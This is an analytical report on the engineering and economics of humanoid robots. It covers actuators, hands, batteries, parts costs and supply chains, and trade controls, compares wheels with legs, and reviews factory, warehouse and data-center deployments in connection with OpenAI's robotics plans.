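High gearing makes the joint slow, though. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm built at KAIST, a South Korean university. Its shoulder actuators have 22:1 gearing and turn at up to 12.8 radians (about two full turns) a second. With 100:1 gearing, the same motor would reach only 2.8 radians a second, less than a third of the speed the designers wanted for swinging the arm.

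High gearing also makes the joint hard to push. A motor resists sudden changes of speed, and the gearbox multiplies this resistance by the square of its ratio, as Sunbeam (2025) explains in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*. At 100:1 the joint resists a knock about 20 times as strongly as at 22:1, and the gear teeth bear the force. Legs hit the ground at every step, so makers typically gear them at only 5:1 to 10:1, according to humanoid.guide, and use 50:1 to 160:1 in arms.

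Low gearing makes the motor hotter. At 22:1, with the 90 percent efficiency that Kim and colleagues measured, the motor needs about 2.1 newton-meters to raise the crate, four times as much as before. Four times the torque takes four times the current, and heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would produce about 16 times the heat.

Heat is also why peak torque is a misleading figure. The KAIST shoulder actuator weighs 1.5 kilograms and can produce 180 newton-meters, but only for 26 seconds. It can sustain 56 newton-meters for half an hour. Its torque density, the torque it produces per kilogram, is therefore either 120 or 37 newton-meters, depending on which number the maker chooses to print. For short overloads, the relation that Kim and colleagues use gives the time before the actuator gets too hot as

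$$t \approx 26 \left(\frac{180}{\tau}\right)^2 \text{ seconds}$$

The actuator can therefore hold half its peak torque four times as long as the full peak. At lower loads it lasts longer than the formula predicts, because heat has time to spread into the metal of the arm. A designer could add more metal or a fan, but the arm would then have to lift the extra weight.

Durability adds another trade-off. Gears that mesh tightly have little slack, which helps precision, but they create friction. As the KAIST gears wore in, their friction fell and their slack grew.

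An actuator also needs sensors. Modern joints usually have two encoders, one on each side of the gearbox, according to humanoid.guide. The gearbox twists slightly under load, so the difference between the two readings gives an estimate of the torque. Motor current alone gives a fair estimate in a joint with low gearing, but friction hides small forces when the gearing is high, so the maker may have to buy a separate torque sensor.

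Despite these conflicts, the KAIST arm met nearly all of its force and speed targets, which its designers had set above the average for adult men. Two arms each moved a 5-kilogram weight for 25 minutes, and a single arm handled 20 kilograms for a minute. This supports Altman, since a university laboratory has built an arm about as strong and fast as a person's. But the arm weighs 8.9 kilograms, more than twice the figure in the crate example, and it has no hand. A one-kilogram hand held 0.6 meters from the shoulder would add about six newton-meters of torque there.

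Better actuators also don't always make a much better robot. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes an actuator with 68 percent higher sustained torque density than a common commercial unit. In a model of a jumping leg, the leg jumped only about 8 percent higher with it. Changing the policy made a far bigger difference in the previous section's handling tests, although jumping and handling are hard to compare.

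### Gearboxes and screws that few companies can make

The 100:1 gearbox in the crate example would probably be a harmonic drive. Inside it, the motor turns an oval plug that presses a thin, flexible, toothed steel cup against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by only a tooth or two, so a compact gearbox gives a large reduction with almost no slack. But the cup bends with every turn of the plug, and the plug turns 100 times for each full turn of the joint. humanoid.guide lists metal fatigue and poor tolerance of shocks among these drives' weaknesses.

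Some robots have planetary roller screws in their legs. The motor turns a threaded shaft, and the threaded rollers around it convert the rotation into a straight push. The rollers touch the thread in many places, so a slim screw can push with thousands of newtons.

McKinsey's April 2026 study *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates harmonic drives and roller screws as likely bottlenecks. Few companies make harmonic drives well, and new production lines need special tooling and long testing. Roller screws have even fewer suppliers, long delivery times and few substitutes. humanoid.guide traces the screw shortage to a single difficult manufacturing step.

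McKinsey also found that most humanoid makers design their own actuators because no supplier sells what they need. OpenAI is probably recruiting for actuator jobs for the same reason. The supply situation is starting to change, since one large automotive supplier signed three partnerships for humanoid actuators within five months.

### Hands

A hand has little room for the motors its joints need. Designers can put the motors in the fingers and palm, which makes the joints easy to control but limits their force and lets heat build up. They can also put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, as in the hand OpenAI used to solve a Rubik's Cube. This makes the hand lighter, but the tendons stretch, rub and go slack. According to patent analyses cited in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Tesla's newest hand has 22 degrees of freedom and 25 actuators in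 the forearm.

Makers accept this complexity because it seems to help. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15 to 38 percent more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15. The benefit shrank beyond 23 degrees. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21, so the study isn't neutral. Some useful jobs can be done with much simpler hands. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry with two-fingered grippers.

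Price is no longer the main obstacle for robot hands. The Shadow hand that OpenAI used costs more than $100,000, but the survey lists a hand with 22 degrees of freedom for about $6,500 and a simpler one with six for $930. The parts for *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a 3D-printed hand, cost about $310.

How long a hand lasts is much less certain, because the published tests measure different things. Aero Hand Open opened and closed more than 400,000 times over about 90 hours without breaking a cable, but it wasn't holding anything. The finger in *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) bent 5,400 times without failing, but the test lasted only three hours. ORCA, an open-source hand, completed 10,000 cycles in a row, but its sense of touch wore out sooner. A robot that relies on touch could therefore lose that sense while its fingers still move well.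 Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reports that the skin on ORCA's fingertips deteriorated after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps and that sensor wires snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000.

The best durability figure for a commercial hand is from the maker of the Wuji Hand, which says it lasts for more than 300,000 grasps. According to the hands survey, that is 30 to 38 working days at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, or about one every three seconds through an eight-hour shift. At that pace, each hand would need replacing about seven times a year, which would cost about $91,000 a year for a robot with two $6,500 hands. A robot that grasped something every 30 seconds could use the same hands for more than a year.

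These numbers are why engineers rank the hand among their biggest problems. humanoid.guide reports that people in the industry's largest program, evidently Tesla's, consider the hand most of the engineering work, although it makes up less than a fifth of the parts cost.

### Batteries

*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey of research on walking and handling, counts batteries among the main hardware limits. It lists running times of four hours for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid and two hours for Unitree's G1. Over an eight-hour shift, Apollo's battery would need to be swapped or recharged once, and the G1's three times.

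The legs use more power to carry a bigger battery, which offsets some of the benefit. A bigger battery also takes up more space in the torso, where designers put heavy parts to keep the limbs light. In the MIT Humanoid, a research robot, the torso holds about 75 percent of the mass.

Batteries are easy to buy, however. Suppliers already make the cells in huge quantities for electric cars, and McKinsey sees little risk of a shortage. OpenAI could cope with a short running time by keeping a charger or charged spare batteries at the robot's workplace.

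### What the parts cost

McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. It divides the cost as follows, with wiring, cooling and other items making up the rest.

| Parts | Share of parts cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Few makers of precision gearboxes, roller screws and magnets |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Plenty of cameras; few suppliers of force and touch sensors |
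| Computing and control | 10–15% | Plenty of chips; no standard, safety-certified controller |
| Structure | 5–10% | Makers will probably be able to buy it in early |
| Battery | 5–10% | Electric-car suppliers already produce at scale |

Actuators' share of the parts cost depends on the robot and on what the analyst counts. *BOM Costs*, a page by the British robot maker Humanoid, cites the research firm Interact Analysis, which puts the share at over 30 percent in elaborate humanoids and over 50 percent in simple ones. The two figures are compatible because an elaborate robot has expensive hands and sensors, which make the joints a smaller part of the total.

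Many in the industry aim to keep the total cost of a robot's parts below $20,000. If half of that went to actuators, a robot with 28 joints would have a budget of about $360 per joint, with nothing left for the motors in its hands. OpenAI would have to design actuators that are cheap to produce and also perform well.

In the best-known comparison of suppliers, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that a humanoid costs about $46,000 with Chinese parts and nearly $130,000 without them, according to Trader Joe's investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) applies the estimate to Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and puts the higher figure at $131,000. Miller's *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (2026) reports a different estimate of about $55,000 for the same robot, including $21,000 for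 the legs and related parts and $9,500 for the hands.

These estimates come from outsiders, who have to guess what Tesla pays for parts it designed itself, so a $9,000 difference between two estimates for one robot is unsurprising. The gap of about $85,000 between Chinese and other suppliers is too large for guesswork to explain, though it could shrink if suppliers elsewhere produced in similar quantities. The estimates cover only parts, not assembly, testing, development or repairs.

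### Magnets and trade barriers

China's advantage is greatest in magnets. A motor produces torque when current in its windings pushes against permanent magnets. If the magnets were half as strong, the motor would need twice the current for the same torque and would produce four times the heat. Humanoid makers therefore use very strong magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey estimates that China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, and has about 90 percent of the capacity for processing them and making magnets. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts the Japanese and American shares of magnet capacity at 3 percent each. It puts China's share of capacity at 40 percent for precision bearings and for encoders. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus.

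In an interview with The Indian Express in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that China leads in making robots because it is strong in electric motors and magnets, according to Krasnova, in *I'm not a pessimist*. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), dated 20 February, also reports that he put China ahead in robots, motors and magnets. The two accounts agree on the substance, but his exact words are uncertain because the first is a machine translation and the second a summary. The remark complicates his later claim about the brain, because a good body may be the easier part for a company with free access to Chinese suppliers but much harder for a company without it.

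That access has become less secure. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which must authorize electronic devices before companies can sell them, barred new foreign-made humanoids and other advanced mobile robots. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) noted that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots. Companies can still import and use models that the commission had already authorized, according to *准入式贸易管控* ("Trade control through market access") by Jiang, Xiong and Ye (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. A new foreign-made model needs conditional approval from the Department of War. OpenAI could still train its policies on an older Chinese humanoid, but it would need that approval to sell a new robot made abroad. This gives OpenAI a regulatory reason to design its own body.

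*China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that China then threatened to retaliate and that the New York Times named rare earths as possible leverage. On 30 November China announced export controls on robots, effective 29 December. The Commerce Ministry's stated reason, quoted in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet its requirements.

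China's new export rules affect humanoids less than the headlines suggested. Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) says the hardware rule targets machines such as heavy robot dogs and generally excludes two-legged robots. It covers joints only if they are for controlled robots and exceed both 200 newton-meters of torque and 100 newton-meters per kilogram. The KAIST actuator would fall below the torque threshold even at its peak. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) instead says small humanoids are exempt because they weigh too little, but it was not based on the full list.

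The controls on software and know-how are broader. They apply to robots with any number of legs and cover simulation tools, systems for collecting data and training AI models, and designs for dexterous hands. An American company might therefore be free to buy a Chinese humanoid but have to wait for a license before the maker could share the software or explain how the hand works. The effect on OpenAI will depend on how freely the ministry grants licenses and whether it also restricts the magnets.

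### One robot or 100,000

For a single robot at a demonstration in 2027, Altman is probably right that the body is the smaller problem. OpenAI could buy every part outside China for an extra $85,000, about a quarter of the lowest salary it advertised for an actuator designer. Technicians could replace the hands between rehearsals, and a two-hour battery would outlast most demonstrations. OpenAI could also choose a task that a simple gripper can do.

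If OpenAI wanted 100,000 robots, most of these advantages would disappear. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its newest pair of hands, by McKinsey's count, so 100,000 similar robots would need 7.8 million actuators. The robots would also have to be nearly identical, because a policy has to work on every robot, not just the one that engineers tuned by hand. For comparison, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley forecast in January that China would ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then doubled that figure and raised it again by June.

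Hands would be the worst shortage. At one grasp every three seconds, the fleet would wear out about 1.4 million hands a year. Even at one grasp every 30 seconds, it would need about 140,000 replacements a year, about twice the roughly 70,000 robot hands that Chinese market trackers expect to be shipped in 2026. Tesla has far more manufacturing experience than OpenAI and has still struggled to produce Optimus in quantity.

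OpenAI could pay another company to assemble the robots, as Apptronik has done with the contract manufacturer Jabil, but that company would still need the same gearboxes, screws and magnets. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers won't build large production lines until robot makers promise steady orders, and robot makers can't promise them while the parts are so expensive. OpenAI might be able to end this standoff by ordering robots for its own data centers, if it could afford to commit to several years of purchases before the robots had proved useful.

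## Does a robot need a human shape? The argument tested

Legs and related parts make up more than a third of Miller's cost estimate for Tesla's Optimus. Altman justifies the human shape with what humanoid.guide calls the standard rationale. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. People have designed buildings, tools and machines for human bodies.
2. A robot with a human shape can use them unchanged.
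3. One general design can therefore do many different jobs.

Altman stated the first step of the argument and left the others mostly implicit. Figure's chief executive, in a passage Brooks quotes, stated the conclusion that the alternative to one humanoid is "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks".

### Which parts of the body a job needs

People have also designed much of the world for wheels. Factories move parts on carts, hospitals push beds through corridors, and many public buildings have ramps and elevators. Most objects also require only part of the human shape, which the argument treats as a single thing. Turning a door handle takes a hand at the right height, typing takes fingers, and using stairs, ladders or pedals takes something like legs. Size matters almost everywhere. *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021) points out that small robots can do little of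 use in spaces meant for people.

Stairs are the best argument for legs. A robot on ordinary wheels can't carry laundry upstairs, so it is much less useful in a two-story house, even if it would spend only a few minutes a day on the stairs. But a robot can climb without looking human. Li Yan (2026), in *具身智能的“形态之争”* ("The battle over form in embodied AI"), describes a four-legged Chinese robot with wheels on its feet that rolls on flat ground and steps over obstacles. It weighs no more than 20 kilograms and runs for over three hours.

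Legs add little on a flat factory floor. Xu Xiaoshun, who heads intelligent equipment technology at the carmaker SAIC-GM's powertrain unit, called wheeled humanoids the better choice for now, according to Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026). Xu said they were more efficient and easier for workers to accept, and that two-legged models still break down too often. Xu's opinion carries some weight because the company uses robots and doesn't sell them.

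Technicians roll racks and lifting equipment through server aisles, so a wheeled robot can usually get to the machines. It is harder to reach the top of a rack, which takes a tall or extendable body, and to work among dense cables, which takes good hands. A data center under construction, however, has stairs, debris and open trenches. Helping skilled workers build infrastructure, which Altman has talked about, is therefore a better reason for OpenAI to give a robot legs than running a finished data center.

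The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, tested robots on jobs such as opening doors and climbing stairs. Most teams at the 2015 finals brought purely two-legged robots, but four of the top five combined legs with wheels, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018). The winner, from KAIST, was a humanoid that could walk or kneel and roll. The result shows that a course built around human surroundings didn't favor a purely human shape, but it is weak evidence about today's machines because walking robots have improved greatly since then.

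### Walking and rolling compared

The cleanest comparison of energy use comes from a single robot that can both walk and roll. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30.7-kilogram humanoid, 1.3 meters tall, whose feet turn into wheels. The researchers sent it back and forth over an 8-meter course and recorded the power from its battery. The table gives the results at a commanded speed of 1 meter per second. The speeds and energy per meter are approximate values derived from the paper's figures for power and total energy.

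| Mode | Power | Speed reached | Energy per meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 74 W | – | – |
| Walking | 173 W | 0.35 m/s | 500 J |
| Rolling, knees bent | 123 W | 1.1 m/s | 110 J |
| Rolling, knees straight | 111 W | 1.1 m/s | 100 J |

Walking used about five times as much energy per meter, partly because the robot walked at only a third of its commanded speed. A better walking policy would narrow the gap. The difference also matters less for a robot that mostly works in one place. If X2-N covered one kilometer in an eight-hour shift and stood for the rest, walking would raise its total energy use by only about 12 percent. The increase would be far larger in a job that consists mainly of carrying things from place to place.

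Standing still also favors a wheeled base, as long as it has enough wheels. Most legged robots use power just to hold their position, while wheeled ones can stay put indefinitely, according to *Spring-Brake! Handed Shearing Auxetics Improve Efficiency of Hopping and Standing* (2025). A simple calculation shows how much steadier a wide base is. A rigid robot starts to tip when a push at the height of its center of mass exceeds

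$$F = mg\,\frac{b}{h}$$

where $m$ is its mass, $g$ is gravity, $b$ is the horizontal distance from the center of mass to the edge of its support, and $h$ is the height of the center of mass. Take a 60-kilogram humanoid with its center of mass 0.9 meters up and 0.12 meters of foot in front of it. A push of about 80 newtons starts to tip it. A wheeled robot of the same mass, with its batteries low in a base 0.6 meters wide, might have a center of mass at 0.5 meters, and tipping it would take about 350 newtons. The humanoid can save itself by taking a step, but only while its motors and policy are working.

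The wide base can't fit into every gap that a person can stand in. Wheels also don't guarantee stability. X2-N balances on two wheels, and Ning and colleagues found that it was steadier on its feet when standing still and steadier on its wheels when moving.

Legs also add parts that can fail. Two-legged robots typically have 12 powered leg joints, while a wheeled robot can work with only two powered joints in total, according to *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026). If each powered joint failed on average once in 10,000 working hours, one of the 12 would fail about every 830 hours, and one of the two about every 5,000.

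Prices are harder to compare. Li Yan reports that in June 2026 the Chinese company Youibot priced a wheeled two-armed robot at 299,000 yuan (a little over $40,000) and a better-equipped version at 499,000 yuan (about $70,000). Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts alone for a humanoid built in China cost about as much as the cheaper version. But the wheeled robot and the humanoid aren't equivalent, and a small walking humanoid with weak arms can cost much less than either. Wheeled models also have an advantage in strength. One of them, the Galbot S1, can lift 50 kilograms with both arms.

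Companies worldwide released more than 91 humanoid models in the first half of 2026. Of these, 44 had wheels and 41 had two legs, the first time wheeled models had outnumbered two-legged ones. The lead is tiny, and the figures cover models rather than sales, but they suggest that many makers see the human upper body as useful even without legs.

### When a purpose-built machine is better

A machine built for one job can leave out everything the job doesn't need. A forklift can't climb stairs and a fixed robot arm can't move around, but both are still standard equipment because they do their work cheaply. The case for a general robot depends on how much of the day each job takes. A home has dozens of chores that last a few minutes each, so a separate machine for each would sit idle almost all the time. A factory station may repeat one action for a whole shift, which would keep a single-purpose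 machine busy.

SAIC-GM has a humanoid at such a station. Gasgoo reports that it loads more than 1,000 battery cells in a shift, or about one every 29 seconds, at 80 percent of a person's capacity. A machine designed only for loading cells could probably work faster, but the carmaker would have to design it, find room for it and perhaps rebuild it when the battery changed. A humanoid makes sense there if it avoids enough of that engineering to make up for its slower pace. If robots go into industry first, as Altman expects, they will start where the ability to do many different jobs is least valuable.

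### What a fall can do

A standing robot stores energy in its raised weight, and a fall releases it. For a 60-kilogram robot with its center of mass at 0.9 meters, the energy is

$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 530 \text{ joules}$$

The falling robot would have as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from almost 11 meters. If it toppled like a stiff pole 1.8 meters tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second, or 26 kilometers an hour. A person it struck would absorb only part of that energy, but even that could cause a serious injury. A wheeled robot of the same mass can brake, and at 1.1 meters per second it carries about 36 joules.

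Brooks made the best-known argument about how this danger grows with size. If a robot keeps its proportions, doubling its height doubles its width and depth too, so its mass grows eightfold. Brooks concluded that a robot twice the size of today's small humanoids would need eight times the energy to keep its balance. The energy of a fall grows even faster, because the larger mass also starts twice as high:

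$$\frac{E_2}{E_1} = 2^3 \times 2 = 16$$

A half-size copy of the 60-kilogram robot would weigh 7.5 kilograms and release only about 33 joules. People who have stood comfortably beside a small humanoid at a trade show have therefore learned little about how safe a full-size one is. A maker can't avoid the problem by building a smaller robot, because the robot has to be large enough to reach the shelves and handles that justified its human shape.

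Brooks also worries about the moments before a humanoid falls, when it drives its legs hard to recover its balance. If it fails, the legs are already moving fast, and cutting the power doesn't stop them. The physics is the same regardless of his commercial interest in wheels. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot.

Developers have several replies, one of which is to build lighter robots, since taller robots don't need the same proportions as shorter ones. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a life-size humanoid weighing 42 kilograms. With its center of mass at 0.9 meters, it would release about 370 joules in a fall, 30 percent less than the 60-kilogram robot. They also warn against toughening a robot with thicker metal, because the extra mass makes each impact worse.

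Instead they covered the robot with pads that are soft to the touch but stiffen under a sudden blow. When they dropped a 5-kilogram weight from one meter, a 6-millimeter pad cut the peak force by 70 percent and a 12-millimeter pad by 87 percent. The padded robot survived 3-meter drops and tumbles down long staircases. But the 5-kilogram weight hit with only about 49 joules, less than a tenth of the energy of the 60-kilogram robot's fall, and the drop tests did not measure injuries to people.

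Robots can also learn to limit the damage to themselves when they fall. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize when a Unitree G1 could no longer recover. A second policy then takes over and spreads the impact over more of the body and a longer time. This reduced the peak contact force by 68.3 percent. The training score penalized blows to the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as blows to the torso, since those parts are fragile and expensive. The score did not account for bystanders, so a robot could protect its cameras by rolling into someone's legs.

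For now, many companies keep people away from the robots. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who apparently works at Agility Robotics, the maker of the Digit humanoid, replied that industry already accepts workcells, which physically separate robots from workers. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a Digit that could safely leave its cell "a conservative timeline", but Brooks was unconvinced. Fencing in a humanoid also weakens the reason for building one, because a company that has to rearrange its floor around the robot could consider a purpose-built machine instead.

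### Does a human shape help a robot learn?

Other developers also argue for the human shape on the grounds that a robot resembling a person can learn more easily from recordings of people. Figure says skills can transfer directly from everyday video because its humanoids' viewpoint and joints mirror ours. If so, this could offset some of the drawbacks of a humanoid body, since robot data is scarce.

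For handling objects, most of the benefit of a human shape should come from the hands, arms and cameras. The startup Genesis AI has built its business on this idea. Its robot, Eno, has dexterous hands on a wheeled base (Popa, 2026, *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*). The company collects training data from people wearing $300 sensor gloves, reportedly at a fraction of the cost of teleoperation. Genesis hasn't yet shown that Eno works well for customers, but its training method requires human-like hands but not legs.

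Even the hands may matter less as models improve, since Physical Intelligence's larger models can transfer skills from human video to robots with simple grippers. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that uses the company's AI to pack orders and load boxes. Human data does help legged robots with tasks that use the whole body, such as crouching or bracing against a heavy door. Human motion also helped Figure's Helix 02 learn to balance, but a robot on a stable base wouldn't need to learn that.

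### Where the two sides really disagree

Proponents can accept nearly all these costs and still make a good argument based on production volume. Suppose a humanoid costs 50 percent more to build than a wheeled robot at equal volume, and that costs fall 15 percent each time total production doubles. If the humanoid sold ten times as many units because it was more versatile, it would end up about 13 percent cheaper to build than the wheeled robot. Customers would also avoid paying to adapt their buildings. Some investors find this so convincing that they asked Brooks why his company used wheels, telling him everyone knew that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years.

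Skeptics can answer that a wheeled robot shares most of these savings. It can use the same arms, hands and AI model as a walking one, so a maker can produce those in volume and fit legs only for customers who need them. Galbot told Li Yan that its models can run on different bodies and that the job should determine the shape. Brooks also doubts that volume will cut the price of robots as much as it cut the price of computers. A machine that lifts real loads can't shrink like a chip, and he thinks prices might fall by a factor of four at most, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Companies on this side have also attracted investment, including $105 million in seed funding for Genesis.

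The skeptics have the better argument for flat workplaces, but the proponents' case is stronger for homes with stairs and for construction sites, if falls become much less dangerous. Some engineers are trying to combine wheels and legs. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Atlas on wheels makes the case for hybrid locomotion* that Boston Dynamics recently replaced the feet of its Atlas humanoid with scooter wheels, which the robot's software treated as ankle joints that could keep turning. O'Shei argues that such a robot could roll across smooth concrete and use its legs at thresholds and debris, where fixed wheels get stuck.

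OpenAI doesn't have to decide yet whether robots need a human shape, because its plan also includes robots with other shapes. If legs turn out to be a mistake, much of the work on actuators, hands and models would still be useful. Even the promised humanoid might have wheels instead of legs. Xu says that China's new national standards count wheeled models as humanoids, and Brooks predicts that future humanoids will have wheels for feet and still be called humanoids.

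## Humanoids at work in factories, data centers and homes

Altman expects OpenAI's robots to work in infrastructure and manufacturing before they reach homes. In late October 2026, he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI would focus its robotics program on data centers, according to The Next Web. That makes it more likely that OpenAI will be the first customer for its own robots.

Those robots may not be humanoids. The Chinese news outlet The Paper reported in September that OpenAI also plans special-purpose machines for data centers. The best evidence of what a humanoid could do for OpenAI comes from factories and warehouses, where other companies' robots are already in use.

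### Factories and warehouses

Far fewer humanoids are at work than makers have sold. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are really working. Most of the others provide entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites this estimate and one from Helen Fang of the bank HSBC, who puts factories at about half of demand for Chinese humanoids. The two estimates are compatible because a factory can buy a robot long before the robot does useful work.

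Figure's trial at BMW is one of the best documented. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two Figure 02 robots spent 11 months in the body shop of the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina. This followed a trial of several weeks that BMW Group had announced. A robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed three of them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 millimeters in two seconds.

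Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts. In ten-hour shifts, five days a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks of work for one robot, so the second may have been mainly a spare. The totals also give a rough average speed:

$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{90{,}000 \div 3 \text{ cycles}} = 150 \text{ seconds per cycle}$$

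The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. The robots either often took longer or spent almost half their running time waiting, perhaps for the line. Figure has not published the actual cycle time or compared the robots with human workers.

Figure also set two reliability goals for the robot, to load correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. It did not publish results for either. At 240 cycles per shift, the average implied by the totals, a robot could make two loading errors per shift and still meet the first goal. To complete nine shifts in ten without an error, it would need to load correctly in about 99.96 percent of cycles.

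The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure had to fit three degrees of freedom, wiring and electronics into a small space there that also got hot. Figure simplified the wrist electronics in its next robot, Figure 03. BMW seems satisfied enough to continue. Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at BMW Manufacturing, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* that the plant will use Figure 03 for sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

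Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has been in use longer. Since 2024 the logistics company GXO has used it at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx. Digit lifts totes (reusable storage bins) off small wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. It also stacks totes on the floor, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

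The 100,000 totes are less impressive when spread over time. Agility was already receiving monthly payments for the work in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and it announced the total in November 2025. Over about 350 working days, that averages roughly 285 totes a day for the whole site, or one every 100 seconds in an eight-hour day. A person could probably go much faster, although the robots may have worked only part of each day. GXO gave the same total in October 2026, so the figure doesn't show the current pace.

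Agility lists three robots at GXO and claims about 98 percent accuracy there "while on-task". If that means the share of totes handled correctly, the robots would mishandle five or six totes a day at the average pace. Neither company has published how many totes each robot moves per hour or how often a person has to help. The number of robots at a site can also be uncertain. Nexithon Technologies points out that the parts maker Schaeffler has said three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility lists eight in its slides.

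GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. The price helps explain why. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, plus a $25,000 setup fee. Leaving out the fee, a customer that used the robot for one eight-hour shift, five days a week, would pay about $49 an hour. GeekWire reports that Digit can work up to 20 hours a day. If it did so every day of the year, the cost would fall to $14 an hour. But if the robot worked at half a person's speed, replacing an hour of human work would take two robot-hours and cost $98 on the single-shift schedule or $28 on the 20-hour one.

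GXO still wants more humanoids and is expanding their use to two more warehouses (Peachey, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, 2026). The robots are due to start work in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, in early 2027 (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). GXO has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik, a rival of Agility. A repeat order from a company that has watched the robots work for two years is better evidence than a video, although GXO is clearly counting on future performance.

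A Chinese trial produced a better error record over a much shorter time. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the cycle for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9, according to Nexithon Technologies. The task count works out to one every 12.6 seconds, which roughly matches the reported cycle. The true error rate is probably below about one in 760. But eight hours is too short to reveal worn parts, and it is unclear whether the 18 seconds was a person's time or an earlier machine's. Clear comparisons are rare, but one exists for the humanoid that loads battery cells at SAIC-GM, which works at 80 percent of a person's capacity.

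| Robot and site | Time at work | Output | Speed against a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | 11 months, 1,250+ hours | 90,000+ parts | No figure | Goal of zero per shift; no result |
| Digit, GXO | Since 2024; no hours for this site | 100,000+ totes | No figure | No figure |
| PIABOT G2, China | 8 hours | 2,283 tasks | Unclear | No errors; no figure for help |

Nearly all these numbers come from companies with robots to sell.

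There is even less evidence about how the robots affect workers. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Fortune that warehouse employees who used to do physical work were becoming managers of the robots. In testimony to the US Senate that names GXO as a customer, Agility said it had focused on jobs with high turnover and high injury rates. Both statements are plausible, but neither includes a count of jobs before and after the robots arrived. GXO's site has three robots, so any effect on employment there would be small.

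### Data centers

Inspection is the easiest data center job for a robot. The robot has to travel along the aisles and look for warning lights, leaks and hot equipment, so it needs cameras and wheels but no hands. Replacing a failed drive is harder but still suits a machine. Many drives sit in trays that slide out of the front of a server, and software can identify the one that failed. The robot would release a latch, pull out the tray and push in a new one. An arm mounted on a rail could do the same, so this job is a weak reason to build a humanoid.

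Cables are much harder. They bend and block one another from view, and their connectors often have to line up to within a millimeter or less, while Figure's robots at BMW had 5 millimeters to spare. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece suggests that this kind of contact is still difficult for a general model. A robot that pulls the wrong cable can also disconnect a working server. Many AI servers weigh considerably more than the 35 pounds Digit can lift or the 50 its successor is supposed to lift, so a robot swapping whole servers would often need a powered lift, as technicians do.

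Construction offers the most work for robots but is the least repetitive. Crews pour concrete, install pipes and power equipment, pull cables through overhead trays and move in racks. A robot could start by carrying materials, which is close to what Digit does now, or by repeating one installation step on rows of identical racks.

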